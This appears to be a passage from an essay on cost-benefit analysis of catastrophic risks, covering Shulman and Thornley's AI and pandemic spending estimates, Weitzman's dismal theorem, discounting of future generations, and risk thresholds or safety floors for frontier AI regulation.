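In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start with a list of measures and ask whether the benefits exceed the cost. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. The combined risk is 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade, which gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

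The AI part of that estimate is too high for their purpose. Ord's 10 percent covers anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, and people could lose control of their future without 5 billion of them dying. However, the total risk does not enter the cost-benefit calculation, which uses only the reduction that the measures would bring. Shulman and Thornley assume at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade:

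- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points off each American's risk of death
- 0.055 percent × 330 million = 181,500 expected deaths avoided
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The 5/9 is the share of the world's population that would die. The measures would cost less than $400 billion, so they pass the cost-benefit test. They would reduce each American's risk of dying by only about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, which is small enough for the VSL to apply. Shulman and Thornley used the Transportation Department's lowest VSL and a high discount rate, and they counted no benefit to other countries.

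With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from assuming that the measures lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1. Using the department's main VSL raises the benefit by a factor of 1.7, and lowering the discount rate from 7 to 3 percent raises it by a factor of 1.5. Under the cautious assumptions, the measures would cost more than the benefit if they lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

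The evidence for the 0.1 figure is thin. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what is known about ours, and argue that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible, but so does 1 in 3,000, and at that rate the program would not be worth its cost. They also assume that a dollar buys about 20 times as much risk reduction as it initially does in Jones's baseline. The disagreement about effectiveness matters far more than any dispute over the VSL.

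Their total is also weak evidence about AI, because about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemize is for preventing pandemics and only $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, the AI money would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 over the decade. The pandemic measures have better support, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, using an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

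### Why several catastrophes need one budget

Their program would cost about 0.14 percent of GDP a year, too little to change how much the country values its remaining money. Spending at the level Jones suggests would change that considerably, and a country that did the same for pandemics and nuclear war could run short of income. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a set of large projects can be a mistake even if each one passes a cost-benefit test.

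In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and at that date. People would give up as much as 40 percent to avert one, so averting either looks worthwhile. The table gives the results, with a welfare score where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
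|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 percent | 25 percent | −5.00 |
| One | 65 percent | 32.5 percent | −4.62 |
| Both | 42 percent | 42 percent | −4.73 |

Averting one catastrophe is better than averting both. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so paying a further 35 percent to avert the second catastrophe would hurt more, and they would be willing to pay only 33 percent.

A second catastrophe can also make a project to avert the first more valuable. People would pay 33 percent to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40 percent if another also threatened to make them poor. For risks of death, a second catastrophe can make the project less valuable, because someone who would have died in a pandemic gains less from protection against AI.

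Martin and Pindyck tried the method on seven threats: a very deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The amounts people would pay to avert each threat alone add up to 46 percent of consumption, but people would pay only 34 percent to avert all seven together. With moderate aversion to risk, the best choice was to avert everything except earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, the climate catastrophe was worth averting, but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes were not. Martin and Pindyck stress that the inputs are rough, and AI is not on their list. But the result is a good reason not to calculate a spending target for AI alone when the target is several percent of GDP.

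### Weitzman's theorem

All of these calculations multiply a loss by a probability and work only if the product is finite. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for some catastrophes the product may be infinite.

The argument starts from a utility function like Jones's, in which an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero. Analysts also have to estimate the spread of future outcomes from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty gives the distribution a "fat tail," in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

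Suppose a disaster of severity *y* reduces consumption to e^(−y) of today's level, and its probability density falls with the fourth power of *y*. A disaster of severity 10 is then 16 times less likely than one of severity 5, but it makes an extra unit of consumption about 22,000 times more valuable because people have so much less. Still worse disasters add even more to the expected value of that extra unit, so the total has no limit. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem." Strictly, the theorem is that people would give up everything they have now for a little more guaranteed consumption later.

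Weitzman did not think society should pay an infinite amount, so he made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on something like a VSL for civilization as a whole. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1 percent. The result of the cost-benefit analysis can then depend mainly on that value, which nobody knows how to estimate, and more data on ordinary years won't help much.

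William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, in which the probability of disaster falls slowly enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He gave the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function, people should pay this even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive. Nordhaus also examined past collapses in consumption and found that the tail of their distribution was not fat enough to produce the infinite result.

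Weitzman had already responded to an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he wrote that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about their mathematical form. An analyst can always remove the infinity by capping the harm, but the answer may then depend on the cap. Weitzman also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate model.

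Nordhaus is right that the loss from a catastrophe need not be infinite. Even the loss from human extinction is limited if only the deaths of living people count. At $9 million each, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $3.1 quadrillion, which is more than 100 times the country's yearly output but still finite. A safeguard that lowered the probability by one in a million would be worth about $3.1 billion. Historical data are less reassuring, because no past collapse could have included the end of humanity. Weitzman's practical point also holds, since the estimate depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is assumed to be. If the end of civilization is ten times as bad as the deaths, the same safeguard is worth about $31 billion.

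Nordhaus also pointed out that a catastrophe no available policy can prevent does not affect the choice between policies, however terrible it is. So analysts need to know how much a safeguard changes the probability of the worst outcomes. Jones had to assume the size of this change, as did Shulman and Thornley.

Weitzman thought the theorem's relevance had to be judged case by case. He considered it less relevant to asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often asteroids hit Earth. He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of disasters that might be as bad as climate change, but his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was more worrying. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), the published version of Nordhaus's critique, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

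### People who are not yet born

Whether extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths depends partly on people who don't exist yet. The VSL is estimated from wages and surveys, so the evidence behind it doesn't cover them. If one catastrophe killed everyone and another killed 99 percent of people, using the VSL would put the second loss at 99 percent of the first, even though only the first would prevent all future generations from existing.

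Longtermists, who are especially concerned with the far future, often argue that this difference is enormous because the future population could be huge, its members would probably have good lives, and a future with more good lives is better. Many people reject the last claim. They think that improving existing people's lives matters, but that nobody is worse off for never having been born. The end of humanity might still be worse than the deaths alone, because it would end projects, cultures and families that living people care about.

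Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. In one study that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when the researchers told them that future life would be much better than life today.

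Jones's model can include future people, but someone has to choose how much weight to give them. His example counts only as many future people as there are in the present population, and values each at twice the remaining value of a present-day American's life. With ten years of cost included, this raises the optimal spending at a 1 percent risk from nothing to 4.9 percent of GDP. Counting trillions of future people would outweigh every other number in the calculation.

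Shulman and Thornley oppose using the longtermist argument to set government policy because it could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They would count future generations only to the extent that living people are willing to pay for them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization. There is some precedent for this in a rule on disability access, for which the Justice Department considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

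This approach is democratic, but it measures how generous living people are, not the interests of future people. If the public became less generous, the calculated value of preventing extinction would fall even though future people would have just as much to lose. Shulman and Thornley reply that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already fund the best ways to reduce existential risk, so going further would add little. Their reply depends on the returns to further spending diminishing as steeply as they expect.

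Discounting raises a similar problem even for people who will certainly be born. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 340 million Americans 200 years from now. At a 7 percent discount rate, preventing it would be worth about $4.1 billion today, the same as preventing 450 deaths this year. At 3 percent, it would be worth as much as preventing about 920,000 deaths this year, which still counts each future death as less than 1 percent of a present one.

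The usual defense of discounting, that money invested now could buy more protection later, works only if people can still prevent the catastrophe then. Investment also cannot compensate victims if the catastrophe leaves nobody to inherit the money. Nordhaus notes that the *Stern Review*, a British report on climate change, argued for discounting the future very little for time alone because the effects of today's emissions last so long. Martin and Pindyck treat the discount rate as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value.

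### Rules that don't need a price

A regulator could avoid these questions by setting a maximum acceptable risk. The NRC staff's benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, works roughly this way. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that AI companies set such limits. Because the risks are hard to estimate reliably, they advised companies to base most decisions on what a model can do, and to use the limits to decide which capabilities are too dangerous.

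A limit on risk doesn't require a dollar value, but it still requires a probability, which for AI is the harder of the two to estimate. A limit can also be a poor guide to spending. Suppose ten companies were each allowed to run a risk of 1 in a million per year of killing everyone in the United States. Together they could impose about 3,400 expected deaths a year, a loss of about $31 billion at the NRC's VSL. A company just under its limit would have no duty to adopt even a very cheap safeguard, while one just over it would have to reduce the risk even if the cost far exceeded the benefit.

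A precautionary rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes when nobody can estimate their probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized broad versions of the precautionary principle because precautions can create new risks. For catastrophic harm, he defends a narrower version in which regulators would pay extra to avoid the worst case, much as people buy insurance, but would still consider the cost. Weitzman described his theorem as supporting a "generalized precautionary principle," but he worried that applying it too literally could stop all progress.

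This is a serious concern with AI, since a delay could also postpone cures or defenses against pandemics. Sunstein's version allows for such losses, but regulators would still have to decide how much extra to pay. Without a stated amount, the rule has the same weakness as the NRC staff's recommendation for filtered vents, because the same argument would apply equally well if the measure cost three times as much.

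The remaining option is a minimum safety standard that applies regardless of cost, like the NRC's duty to ensure adequate protection. The best argument for it is that people who never agreed to a serious risk should not have to bear it because protecting them is expensive. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed in October 2025, makes a demand of this kind. It calls for a ban, with no cost test, on developing AI far more capable than people until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

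Such a floor could block a technology whose benefits greatly exceed its risks. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what counts as safe. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, leaves the NRC to define "adequate protection." A regulator could make the floor more specific by requiring certain measures, such as outside testing before a model's release. Inspectors could check compliance without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but a company might take every required measure and still build a dangerous system.
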